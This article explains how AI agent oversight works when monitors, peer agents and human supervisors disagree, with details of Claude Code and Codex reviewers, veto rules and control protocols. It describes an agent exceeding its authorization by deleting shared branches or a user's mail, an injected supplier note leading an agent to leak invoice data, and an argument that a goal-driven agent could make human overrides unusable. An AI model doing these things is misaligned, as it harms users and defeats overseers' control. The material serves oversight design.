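# Who decides when monitors, peer agents and human supervisors disagree about correcting an AI agent

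## What does it mean for an agent's overseers to disagree?

A long-running agent is an AI system that takes many actions with tools over hours or days, mostly without step-by-step human direction. It may edit code, run commands on a server or sort someone's mail, and it uses the result of each action in choosing the next. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes runs that may last weeks. Because such an agent can delete or publish things irreversibly, its operators often assign it several overseers, who can reach opposite verdicts on the same action.

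A correction is any intervention in the agent's running work, whether by blocking an action, pausing the agent, stopping it, undoing what it did or redirecting it. Corrections can come from a monitor, a peer agent or a supervisor. A monitor is an automated evaluator, usually a separate AI model or a fixed rule, that judges the agent's actions. A peer agent is another AI agent that works alongside the first and can review its actions or object to them. The supervisor is the human who directs the agent and is responsible for its work. A flag is a judgment by a monitor or peer agent that an action should not go ahead. An approval is a supervisor's permission, which she may have given long before any flag was raised.

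### One deletion, three verdicts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal log of agent incidents. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code, and it can exist both on a programmer's own machine and on the server that the whole team shares. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on her own machine.

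Suppose the same request goes out on a Monday, with more overseers in place. By Wednesday the agent has picked forty branches on the shared server and prepared the command to delete them. A monitor flags the command. A peer agent running tests on the same project checks the list and finds nothing wrong. The supervisor's approval from Monday is on record. Two of the three overseers seem to be in favour, but it is far from clear that all three judged the same thing.

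### What each corrector has to go on

The supervisor typically approves a goal before anyone knows which commands it will take. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a planning mode in which the agent normally edits nothing until the user approves a written plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can then let the agent carry out the plan under a monitor's review, without routinely asking for approval. The alternative is runtime approval, where the agent stops before an action and waits for a human answer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counted 15 production systems with some form of it. Some systems let the supervisor edit the action before it runs or attach comments, as well as approve or reject it, and she can usually stop the whole run.

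A monitor intervenes later and closer to the agent's action. The one in Claude Code, which Anthropic calls a classifier, receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot argue the monitor into a bad decision. It also removes the commands' output, which might contain hostile instructions. The monitor in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) does receive outputs, in shortened form, along with a report of what the command did when it ran. The system then decides whether to keep the result. Both monitors can block a single action and return a reason, after which the agent looks for another way. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model reviews the whole course of the work. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let it continue if the alarm was false.

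Peer agents mostly know their own share of the work. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, each agent in a Claude Code team has its own context window (the text that a model can take into account at one time), and the lead agent's conversation with the user does not carry over to the others. The peer agent in the branch case might therefore never have received Monday's request. A peer also has little power to correct another agent. It can send messages and challenge findings, but even the lead can only ask a teammate to shut down, and the teammate may refuse and give its reasons. When a teammate submits a plan to the lead, the software approves it on arrival without any review by the lead, so the approval is not evidence that the lead agreed.

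Some of the disagreement over the forty branches may have little to do with anyone's judgment, because the overseers had different information. The monitor had a command and a vague request, the peer agent had a list of names, and the supervisor had only an intention from Monday.

### Four things to disagree about

Suppose the monitor raised its flag because some of the branches might still be in use. This is a dispute about facts, which can be settled by checking the branches. The monitor can't check them if it never receives command output, but the agent may already have the date of the last change to every branch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a fix of this kind, in which the monitor now gets the current state of the code before a command that could discard unsaved work. For the forty branches, a list of recent changes and of work awaiting review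 would serve a similar purpose. The supervisor's approval can't settle the dispute, because it doesn't affect whether a colleague is using a branch.

It helps if a monitor can report that it lacks evidence. The monitor in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) can return "allowed", "violation" or "unknown", and it returns "unknown" when its record of earlier events is incomplete. A monitor with only the first two verdicts would have to choose one of them in that case. If it chose "violation", overseers couldn't tell from the flag whether the action was forbidden or the monitor lacked evidence.

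Even if everyone agrees that the branches are idle, the monitor may still flag the deletion on the ground that "clean up old branches" did not cover the shared server. This dispute is about authorization, and more facts about the branches will not settle it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) compared a human's labels with an AI judge's on 100 agent runs, and the two differed on 3 of them over whether the agent had exceeded its authorization. In one, the agent was told to send a booking agent some performance dates, and it also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. The human and the AI judge agreed on what the agent had sent, but the human called the extra details unauthorized and the judge called them context.

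Only the supervisor can say what she meant, so the remedy is to ask her a narrow question that names the shared server and the forty branches. Until she answers, the system needs a rule for interpreting her earlier words, and the published rules are strict. Under Anthropic's configuration guide, "clean up the repo" does not authorize overwriting the code's shared history, but a request that names that action does. Under the auditing rules in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), neither an earlier approval for different work nor a question, however enthusiastic, counts as permission. In most of the monitor misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had correctly recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user's consent covered the action. A peer agent's good opinion of the list does not help establish consent, and in Claude Code a teammate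 cannot consent on the user's behalf.

She might answer that she did mean the server, but a dispute about policy could remain, because the company may not allow anyone to delete shared branches this way. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reprints part of the monitor's default rules as of March 2026, which list deleting remote branches among the "soft" denials. Under Anthropic's distinction, a specific request from the user clears a soft denial, but no request clears a "hard" one. If the rule is soft, the policy dispute therefore becomes a question of whether she authorized the deletion. If it is hard, the question should go to whoever sets the rules instead of the supervisor. Settling it case by case would be a mistake anyway, because the same conflict would recur with the next batch of branches.

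The last possibility is that everyone was right at the time. On Monday the branches were idle and the approval covered them, but on Tuesday a colleague put new work on one of them. Computer security calls this a gap between "time of check" and "time of use". *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the idea to AI agents, which may read the state of something in one step and act on it in a later one, after an attacker or an ordinary outside process has changed it. The remedy is to check again immediately before acting, and to treat an approval as permission only for the situation the supervisor knew about. This is difficult in practice. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports that the three defences in *Mind the Gap* together reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%.

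The action, as well as the circumstances around it, can change after a human approves it. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a taxonomy of six ways in which the software around an agent executes something other than what a human approved. If the list grew from forty branches to forty-three after the supervisor read it, she approved a different command from the one the agent would now run.

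A flag does not always show what kind of disagreement is involved. In most Claude Code sessions, the agent receives the name of the rule the monitor matched instead of a written explanation. The label "Git Destructive" would fit the branch deletion in any of the four disputes, so someone still has to work out whether to look at the server, ask the supervisor, consult the rules or check the dates.

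### Two ways for a corrector to be wrong

When a monitor flags an action that a supervisor has approved, and both are judging whether it does harm, one of them is wrong. Either the monitor has stopped a harmless action or the supervisor has let a harmful one through. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that a corrector lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks.

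Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. A monitor blocks 16 of the 20, a miss rate of 20%, and also blocks 49 of the 980 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 5%. The supervisor sees only the resulting 65 flags, 49 of which are wrong. Because harmful actions are rare, she would be right to dismiss about three flags in four even though the monitor catches most of the harm, and she might understandably come to dismiss them all.

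The two rates need to be read together, because a corrector that approves everything has a false alarm rate of zero and a miss rate of 100%, and one that refuses everything has the reverse. Between these extremes, lowering one rate tends to raise the other. Anthropic's monitor has a second, slower stage that rechecks whatever the first flags, which removes most of the false alarms but lets a few more dangerous actions through. Measuring either rate also requires knowing which actions were harmful, and in a dispute about authorization, like the one over the performance dates, that may be what is in doubt.

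### Approving the steps and approving the outcome

So far the dispute has been over a single command. Now suppose the agent first deletes the branches on the supervisor's own machine, which is harmless because the server has copies. The next day it deletes them from the server, and a reviewer who assumes that people keep their work on their own machines considers this harmless too. The work is lost even though each deletion had a reasonable approval.

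*SafetyDrift* (2026) formally defines safety drift as a sequence of actions *a*₁ to *a*ₜ that violates a safety requirement as a whole, even though a monitor classifies each action as safe given its immediate context. For example, reading an internal document is fine and so is sending an email, but reading a document that contains passwords and then sending an email may leak them. A monitor that evaluates each step separately cannot catch this, however accurate it is on single steps, because no single step is a violation.

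Hossain and colleagues describe a similar case from accounting. A user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Midway, instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and the file name is unremarkable. To catch the problem, their monitor records what data went into each file, including data that came through earlier files. In their tests, the full monitor detected 69 of 80 violations that built up over several steps, while a version without memory of earlier steps detected 16.

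People have the same trouble, and Hossain and colleagues measured how much better information helps them. They had 80 volunteers make 960 approval decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's restrictions. Participants approved 55% of the forbidden requests when they saw a conventional short prompt, and 32.5% when they also saw the user's original restriction and a full log of events. When the same facts were arranged around the consequence of the pending action, they approved 24.2%. This last improvement is uncertain, because the interval around the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero, and the new arrangement made no difference for violations that ran through several steps. The volunteers also saw far more bad requests than a working supervisor would. Still, an approval from someone who saw only the final step is weak evidence that they wanted the result.

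Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes the gap as one between levels. People authorize a task, the software checks operations, and the harm occurs in the outcome. He writes that an approval record might show forty-seven approvals without showing what they lead to.

One response is to have the supervisor approve the outcome, or at least the plan. People may take this more seriously than approving single actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see and only 3% of single permission prompts, though plans may also deserve rejection more often or invite more changes of mind. An outcome that the supervisor set at the start also has to stay on record until the end of the run. Huang recounts how a researcher at Meta told an email agent to suggest deletions and wait for her approval; the agent's memory system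 dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting her mail in bulk. Claude Code's monitor re-reads the user's stated limits from the conversation at each check, but Anthropic warns that a limit can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation to save space. If that happens, a supervisor's instruction on Monday to keep the release branches may no longer protect them on Wednesday.

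## How do a veto, an override and the last word differ?

Whether the forty branches survive Wednesday's disagreement depends on what power each of the three overseers has.

A veto lets one corrector block an action, whatever the others say. If the monitor has a veto over the deletion, its flag is enough to stop the command. But a veto doesn't include the power to make something happen. A monitor that raises no flag has not caused the deletion, because somebody else can still refuse. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, a book on political institutions, quotes the Roman historian Livy on this limit. The tribunes of the common people could block the government's acts but had no share in governing.

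An override is a decision that sets aside a verdict another corrector has already given. If the supervisor reads Wednesday's flag and the monitor's reason for it, and still lets the deletion go ahead, her override is informed. If she clicks "allow" on a prompt that doesn't mention the flag, she has overridden it without knowing. Outvoting a corrector differs from both, since the others may never have considered its reason.

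Some vetoes can be overridden. A two-thirds vote in both houses of the US Congress can override a president's veto, but no majority can override a permanent member's veto in the UN Security Council. Strictly, then, the president has a veto only against majorities smaller than two-thirds. Similarly, a user can override Claude Code's "soft" denials but not its "hard" ones, so only the hard denials are vetoes against the user.

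A corrector has the last word when no other corrector can override its decision. A monitor with an absolute veto has the last word on refusals but not on approvals, because someone else may still stop an action it allows. Responding last doesn't guarantee the last word. A supervisor may approve deleting a shared branch after everyone else has responded, but a company rule against such deletions can still block it.

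Someone can also hold the last word without being able to use it. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that a capable agent with a settled goal has a reason to make human overrides less likely, because an override could revoke the goal. He thinks this holds even if the goal is human welfare, since the agent could keep people from using their veto without harming anyone. In the extreme case, the veto is "preserved in form but never exercisable in force". Clark limits the argument to agents that expect no useful correction from their overseers, and he concedes that people dispute how common agents with settled goals are. The same thing can happen by accident, as when a supervisor formally has the last word but her alerts go to a mailbox she never reads.

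### Scope, duration and appeal

To specify any of these powers, the operator has to decide what it covers, how long it lasts and who can appeal against it. For the forty branches, the settings might look like this:

| Power | What it covers | How long it lasts | Who can appeal, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor's veto | This deletion command | Until the agent withdraws the command or someone overrides the flag | The agent, to the supervisor |
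| Supervisor's override | Deleting these forty branches | Until the command runs or the list changes | A colleague who uses one of the branches, to the owner of the server's rules |
| Supervisor's stop | The whole session | Until she resumes it | The agent, to her |
| Rule owner's last word | All deletions on the shared server | Until the owner changes the rule | Nobody |

If the supervisor's override covered every flag about deletions for the rest of the session, she would have switched off part of the monitor, perhaps without meaning to. An override with no end date may keep letting deletions through after everyone has forgotten the reason for it. An appeal is weaker than an override because the person appealing can only ask for another decision. The operator has to settle whether the action stays blocked until that decision is made.

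*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on controlling agents that act in the physical world, describes five modes of human authority that give a person different powers. If every action needs a person's approval, she has a veto over all of them. If the system asks her only in high-risk situations, her veto covers only the actions it escalates. An interrupt button gives her a veto over continuing an action, but it helps only if she notices the problem in time. If she can take direct control, she can also initiate actions, which a veto does not allow. If she can only review an action afterwards, she has no power over that action.

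### Five rules for combining verdicts

Suppose *n* correctors each return "halt" or "proceed" for an action, and *h* of them return "halt". A decision rule turns these verdicts into an outcome. The table shows five such rules applied to the forty branches, where the monitor returns "halt" and the peer agent returns "proceed". It also counts the supervisor's approval from Monday as a "proceed", which is open to question.

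| Rule | When the action halts | What happens to the branches |
|---|---|---|
| Any single veto halts | *h* ≥ 1 | They stay, because the monitor objects |
| Majority | *h* > *n*/2 | The agent deletes them, by two votes to one |
| Halt only if all agree | *h* = *n* | The agent deletes them, because two correctors did not ask for a halt |
| Fixed rank of correctors | The highest-ranked corrector with a verdict returns "halt" | The agent deletes them if the supervisor ranks first; they stay if the monitor does |
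| Hold until an arbiter decides | *h* = *n*, or the verdicts differ and the arbiter has not released the action | They stay for now, and the arbiter decides |

Nobody changes their mind between one row and the next, and yet the branches survive under some rules and disappear under others.

Three of the rules are one rule with different thresholds, in which the action halts once *h* reaches *k*. With *k* = 1, any corrector can veto the action, and with *k* = *n*, any corrector can veto *halting*, because a single "proceed" keeps the agent going. A majority rule for three correctors gives nobody a veto, and it gives the peer agent's look at a list of names as much weight as the monitor's objection. It also doesn't account for whether the correctors tend to make the same mistakes.

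A fixed rank gives the top corrector the last word on whether to block or allow an action. If there is an arbiter instead, it has the last word on disputed actions, but any corrector can still cause a delay by disagreeing.

Computer security has its own versions of these rules. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0*, a draft from a standards body, describes a language for writing rules about who may do what with a company's data. These rules may come from different owners. For example, a person may set some limits on the use of her data, and the company that stores it may set others. Under "deny-overrides", a single denial blocks the action, so anyone can veto it. Under "permit-overrides", a single permission allows the action, so a denial wins only if nobody permits it. "First-applicable" uses the result of the first rule on the list that applies, which works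 much like a fixed ranking.

The names of such methods can mislead. Ping Identity, which sells access-control software, offers two called DenyUnlessPermit and PermitUnlessDeny. DenyUnlessPermit sounds stricter, but it is stricter only when nobody has given a verdict, because it refuses by default. One permission is enough to satisfy it, so the peer agent's approval would allow the branches to be deleted. PermitUnlessDeny would block this deletion, but it would let the agent do anything on which all the correctors were silent. An operator therefore has to choose a rule for silence as well as for conflict.

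The program ai-tool-guard checks agents' tool calls against a set of rules and applies the strictest verdict among the rules that match, according to its documentation, *Policy Engine*. "Deny" is stricter than "require approval", which is stricter than "allow". Each rule also has a priority, but this only sets the order in which the program tests the rules, so a high-priority permission cannot cancel a low-priority denial. If one rule denies an action and another would send it to a human for approval, the program denies the action without asking the human.

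### Vetoes over acting and vetoes over correcting

Suppose the agent has deleted the branches and the monitor proposes to restore them from a backup. The peer agent objects because its tests depend on the branches being gone. If any single veto halts any action on the server, the peer's objection stops the restoration, even though the same rule would have let a single veto stop the deletion.

Operators should grant a veto over an agent's actions separately from a veto over corrections to that agent, because the first protects people from the agent's mistakes and the second protects the agent's work, including its mistakes. A reasonable arrangement would let a peer agent object to a rollback but not block it. Some corrections do need a check, since a rollback may overwrite work that a colleague has added in the meantime, and someone who can see the whole server should perhaps be able to stop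 the rollback. A pause usually destroys much less, so there is little reason to let another agent veto one.

American mining law also treats repair separately. Under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Imminent dangers and harms*, a mine under a stop order must continue reclamation, the work of restoring the land, unless the order directly concerns that work.

Direction matters more as the number of veto holders grows, and Tsebelis's theory of veto players helps to explain why. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is necessary for a change to the status quo. Each of them accepts only outcomes that it prefers to the status quo. If *W*₁ is the set of outcomes that the first veto player would accept, *W*₂ the set for the second and so on, then the outcomes that can replace the status quo are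 those in all the sets at once:

*W* = *W*₁ ∩ *W*₂ ∩ … ∩ *W*ₙ

Tsebelis calls *W* the "winset". Adding a veto player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but never enlarge it. Change therefore tends to get harder as veto players are added, especially if they want very different things. Adding a player whose preferences lie among those of the existing players makes no difference, which Tsebelis calls the absorption rule. By the same reasoning, a second monitor adds no further constraint if it flags only what the first already flags.

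In a footnote to the later book, Tsebelis adds that "winset of the default outcome" would be more exact. In a legislature, the default is mostly the existing law. He expects many veto players to preserve high deficits in a country used to them, such as Italy, and low deficits in a country like Switzerland. The operator chooses the default for an AI agent.

Extra vetoes make harm less likely only when the default is safe. Suppose a change needs the agreement of three overseers, and each agrees with probability 0.8, independently of the others, which is a simplification. All three agree with probability 0.8³, or about 51%. The vetoes then block about half the proposed deletions if the agent waits by default, but they also block about half the attempts to stop the agent if it keeps running by default. With five overseers, the chance that all agree falls to about 33%.

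In the theory, whoever makes the proposals also has power. This "agenda setter" puts a take-it-or-leave-it proposal to the veto players, so it can pick its favourite among the options they would accept. In the branch case, the agent is the agenda setter because it chose the pattern that selected the forty branches. The overseers can use a veto to refuse that list but not to write a better one.

### Joint consent

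Some older security designs give each of two parties a veto, with refusal as the default. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, calls this principle separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people, programs or organizations can hold the keys. When they do, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat the protection (quoted in Shostack + Friends, *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*, 2005).

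The two-person rule applies this to people. The two members of a Minuteman missile crew must agree that a launch order is valid and then turn separate keys at the same moment. The key slots are too far apart for one person to reach both. A security control from NIST, the US standards institute, is closer to the branch case. myctrl.tools' *Dual Authorization For Deletion Or Destruction* reproduces the control, which requires two qualified people to delete backups that an organization has designated and suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder.

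Separation of duties is a broader arrangement that makes different people responsible for different parts of a task. For example, an employee who requests a payment can't also approve it. OASIS mentions large financial transactions that need approval from several people in different roles.

Joint consent means that either party can refuse and neither can override the other. A monitor and a supervisor provide this only if they judge separately. If the supervisor approves because the monitor raised no flag, and the monitor raises no flag because the supervisor approved, nobody has checked the deletion. They must also consent to the same thing, which they did not do in the branch case.

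Requiring two people makes more sense for a destructive action than for an emergency stop. NIST's similar control for audit records doesn't require the second person when public safety depends on an immediate response.

### Stopping and restarting

Some industries let almost anyone stop work but very few people restart it. Under the offshore drilling rules in the US Code of Federal Regulations, operators must give all personnel the authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Anyone who receives a stop order must comply immediately. Work can resume only when the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility decides that there is no imminent danger, and the decision must be recorded in writing. Everyone on the facility must know who holds this authority at all times, including after a handover. An AI agent that runs for weeks would need a similar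 rule about who can restart it, because its supervisor won't always be on duty.

Under *Technical specifications* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a company whose nuclear reactor exceeds a safety limit cannot decide on its own to restart it. The company must shut the reactor down, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, review and record the cause, and wait for the Commission to authorize a restart.

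The case for separating the power to stop an agent from the power to restart it is that a needless stop usually wastes time, while a premature restart may cause the harm the stop was meant to prevent. With the forty branches, the monitor, the peer agent or the supervisor could each pause the deletion, but only the supervisor could resume it, after reading the flag. The monitor could then veto continuing the deletion, but it would not have the last word.

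If the agent is too easy to stop, the supervisor may spend her day dismissing false alarms. The offshore rule allows stop orders only for dangers of death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm, and an operator could set similar limits on when a peer agent can stop the work. Another problem is that the person who can restart the work may also be the one who most wants it finished. The supervisor asked for the clean-up, so she isn't a neutral judge of whether it should continue. An outside authority like the Commission would be more neutral, but the agent would probably have to wait longer for a decision.

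### An approval that came before the flag

The supervisor's approval on Monday does not override the monitor's flag on Wednesday, because an override sets aside a verdict that already exists. She couldn't have weighed a reason that nobody had given yet. Her approval is still evidence of what she wanted.

This changes some of the outcomes for the forty branches. Suppose the approval doesn't count as a verdict on the command, and the system is fail-closed, meaning it treats a missing verdict as a refusal. A majority vote now halts the deletion, by two to one. A fixed rank with the supervisor at the top also halts it, although that rule allowed it before. A rule that halts only if all agree still allows the deletion, because the peer agent doesn't object. So a system that counts old approvals as current votes may be settling disputes in a way nobody chose.

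One might object that a clear advance instruction should settle the matter. Suppose the supervisor had written on Monday, "Delete these forty branches from the shared server, even if some contain work that exists nowhere else." She named the action and the place and foresaw the likely problem. If the system asks her again on Wednesday, she may reasonably conclude that careful instructions are a waste of time. If she has the authority to override a flag on Wednesday, it is hard to see why she can't use that authority in advance on Monday.

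I think much of this objection is right.

If the monitor raised its flag because nobody had authorized a deletion on the shared server, or because the work exists nowhere else, her instruction resolves the flag and leaves nothing to override. In effect, she narrowed the monitor's veto in advance, for one list and one reason. She may do this as long as she has the authority to relax the rule behind the flag.

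Her instruction doesn't cover reasons she hadn't foreseen. If a colleague began using one of the branches on Tuesday for an urgent repair, she learns something from the flag that she didn't know when she wrote the instruction. She might still want the branch deleted, but nobody can know without asking her. She could have written "whatever the monitor finds", but that would switch the monitor off for this command, which she may not have the authority to do.

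A workable test is to compare the reason for the flag with the wording of the approval. If the approval addresses that reason, and the supervisor had the authority to waive it, the deletion can go ahead. If it doesn't, she still has to decide. The agent shouldn't make this comparison, because it proposed the deletion.

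## How do coding agents in use settle a conflict between reviewer and user?

Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex can both use a separate AI model to compare the agent's next action with what the user has said. This reviewer approves or refuses actions that would otherwise wait for the user's approval, so it is a monitor and usually also the arbiter. The user and the reviewer can still disagree, because the reviewer may refuse something the user thinks she asked for.

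Both companies introduced these reviewers because approval prompts were wearing people down. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that some Codex users responded to the prompts by switching to a mode in which the software enforces no limits, some by writing rules that let whole families of commands through, and some by approving commands they didn't fully understand.

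### Claude Code's order of checks

Auto mode is the setting in which Claude Code's classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's documentation for it has no date, but it covers releases up to at least version 2.1.283. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, each action goes through a fixed order of checks, and the first one that applies decides the matter:

1. Claude Code looks for a permission rule that matches the action. Users and administrators write these rules in advance, as patterns. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule brings up a prompt for the user, and an "allow" rule usually lets the action run.
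2. If no rule matches, Claude Code lets the agent read files and make most edits inside the project folder.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier.

An action that a deny rule blocks therefore never reaches the classifier, and nothing the user writes to the agent can unblock it. Deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips nearly all other checks.

Allow rules are a weak point because a command that matches one can run without review. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends the broadest rules, such as one that permits every Python command. Narrower rules still apply, and Anthropic warns that one can let a destructive command through if the rule's author didn't foresee some option or file name. A separate setting sends almost every shell command to the classifier, even if it matches an allow rule, but this adds some delay.

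The classifier has its own set of rules, with four levels of precedence:

- Hard denials come first, and a written exception can't clear them any more than the user can. The built-in list has a single rule of this kind, against sending data where it shouldn't go.
- Soft denials come next. The built-in list includes force-pushes, production deployments and running a script straight from the internet.
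- An allow entry is a written exception, and it clears any soft denial that it matches.
- An explicit request from the user, one that directly and specifically describes the action, clears the soft denials that remain.

A model interprets the classifier's rules, which are written in ordinary prose, and may misread them. Permission rules are patterns that the software matches mechanically, so they may miss a command that is worded differently. For example, an ask rule for commands that begin with "git push" doesn't match a command with an option between "git" and "push". For a checkpoint that reads the whole command, Anthropic recommends a hook, a script that Claude Code runs before the action.

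### Why "clean up the repo" is not enough

A user who asks a coding agent to "clean up the repo" hasn't authorized a force-push, which overwrites a branch's shared history and can erase colleagues' work. The request names only a goal, and the agent chose the force-push as a means to it. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

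If general requests counted as consent, the soft denials would rarely block anything. An overeager agent is nearly always working towards something the user asked for, so it could justify almost any destructive step as part of that request.

The rule is harder on users who don't know the technical terms. A user might want exactly what a force-push does without knowing what it's called. But she probably also doesn't know that it can erase a colleague's work, so a question that explains this would serve her better than a generous reading of her request.

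A user can restrict the agent with much less precise wording than she needs to permit something destructive. This seems sensible, for the same reason that an agent should be easier to stop than to restart. If she writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that the default rules would allow. If she writes "wait until I review before deploying", the restriction stays until she lifts it in a later message, even if the agent judges that she has reviewed the work.

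### When a developer and her organization disagree

An organization can add rules to the classifier through centrally managed settings, and developers can add their own. A developer can't remove the organization's entries, but an allow entry overrides a soft denial no matter who wrote either one. Anthropic says the combined list is "not a hard policy boundary". For example, if an organization lists the deletion of shared branches as a soft denial, a developer can add an exception that allows it.

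A hard denial would still block the action despite the user's exception, but only while the classifier is reviewing the agent's actions. If she switches to Manual mode, Claude Code asks her about the action instead. For anything that must never run, Anthropic tells organizations to put a deny rule in the managed settings.

The classifier ignores auto-mode settings stored in the project folder. Otherwise, a developer who downloaded someone else's code could also download that person's exceptions.

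### After Claude Code denies an action

When Claude Code's classifier denies an action, the agent receives an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. The user gets a notice, which may name the rule the classifier matched, and can look up the rule's full wording with a command. Claude Code also adds the action to a list of recent denials.

If the user wanted the action, she can say so in her next message and let the agent try again. She can also mark the action for retry in the list, and Claude Code then tells the agent that it may repeat the call. For actions she expects to need often, she can add an allow entry or add the destination to those the classifier treats as trusted.

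Claude Code denies an action when the classifier gives no verdict, for example because its answer was unreadable or a separate safety check refused its request. In these two cases, Claude Code doesn't add the action to the list of recent denials, so the user can't mark it for retry there.

If the classifier blocks an action three times in a row, or 20 times in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user, who then decides. If the user approves the prompted action, auto mode resumes. Any allowed action resets the consecutive count, but the total carries on through the session and resets only when it triggers a pause. Users can't change either limit.

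During an unattended run, there may be nobody to ask for permission. According to Anthropic's engineering post on auto mode, written when the classifier ran on the older Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code ends such a run once denials reach the limit. According to the current documentation, it instead refuses the action and lets the agent keep working, unless the operator has connected another way of asking for permission. Operators therefore can't rely on these limits to end an overnight run after repeated denials.

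### Codex's route from the sandbox to the reviewer

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in late April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent can change files in the project folder by default but can't use the network. It also can't change the folder where Git, the version-control program, keeps the project's branches and history.

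OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes what happens when the agent needs to cross that boundary:

1. The agent requests approval for a particular action.
2. Codex sends the request to a reviewer agent, if the user has turned Auto-review on. Otherwise she gets the request herself.
3. The reviewer decides whether the action should run and gives its reasons.
4. If it approves, the action runs. If it refuses, the agent has to find a safer way or ask the user.

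This system doesn't review actions that stay inside the sandbox. Turning on Auto-review only changes who answers the requests and doesn't widen the sandbox.

Codex's reviewer reads a shortened transcript that includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant commands with their output. It can also run read-only checks, but OpenAI says it rarely does. Claude Code's classifier normally receives neither the agent's prose nor the commands' output. Codex's reviewer therefore has more facts to use, but also more text that might mislead it.

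Under the reviewer's policy, the risk of an action determines whether it can go ahead. Low- and medium-risk actions can proceed if the policy allows them. A high-risk action needs enough authorization from the user and must not match a deny rule. Critical-risk actions are always refused. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer takes the user's intent into account and approves nominally risky actions if the user has explicitly requested them.

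The default policy is public, and an enterprise can replace the part that deals with its own circumstances. A user can also write a local policy, but the enterprise's requirements take precedence over it. OpenAI (2026) runs Codex this way for its own staff. Its administrators block some websites completely and require Codex to stay in the sandbox, and users can't override these requirements.

Codex also has rules for particular commands. When several rules match, Codex applies the strictest, with "forbidden" ranked above "prompt" and "prompt" above "allow". It blocks a forbidden command without prompting anyone. It runs an allowed command outside the sandbox, also without a prompt, so a careless rule can let many commands skip both safeguards. In OpenAI's internal traffic, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users had allowed every command that begins with "python". Claude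 Code would suspend a rule like that in auto mode. OpenAI advises users to write narrower rules.

OpenAI is still changing Codex's approval system. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.147.0-alpha.6* (2026) lists a new command-line option from August that sends approval requests to automatic review, including in non-interactive runs. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) mentions command rules that require fresh human approval, in an entry from 5 November. Such rules would presumably keep certain commands away from the automatic reviewer, much as ask rules do in Claude Code.

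### After Codex denies an action

When the reviewer refuses an action, Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reasons and tells it not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround or indirect means. The agent may continue only with a "materially safer alternative". Otherwise, it must stop and ask the user.

Codex distinguishes a refusal from a timeout. If the review times out, the action doesn't run, but Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. The agent therefore has no reason to abandon a harmless plan just because the reviewer was slow. Other failures, such as an answer that Codex can't read, also block the action.

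The agent's current turn, meaning its work in response to one user message, ends after three refusals in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. Anything other than a refusal resets the consecutive count. OpenAI gives these figures for the current open-source version, and they could change in a later release.

If the user disagrees with a denial, she can type "/approve" and pick the action from a list of up to ten recent denials. Her approval covers only that exact action, for one retry in the same context. The retry still goes to the reviewer, which can see her approval but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

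What OpenAI calls an override path is closer to an appeal. With this command, the user can add her approval to the evidence and ask for another decision, but she can't make the decision herself. The policy determines how much her approval counts. For most actions it may well be enough, so the command would work like an override in practice. Where the policy doesn't let her approval reverse a denial, she needs whoever controls the policy to change it.

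### How often the user hears about it

Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. They call it illustrative and warn that the proportions depend on the work and how the user set up the sandbox.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox, without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| The reviewer approved | 713 |
| The reviewer denied | 7 |
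| After a denial, the agent continued by a safer route | 4 |
| After a denial, the agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

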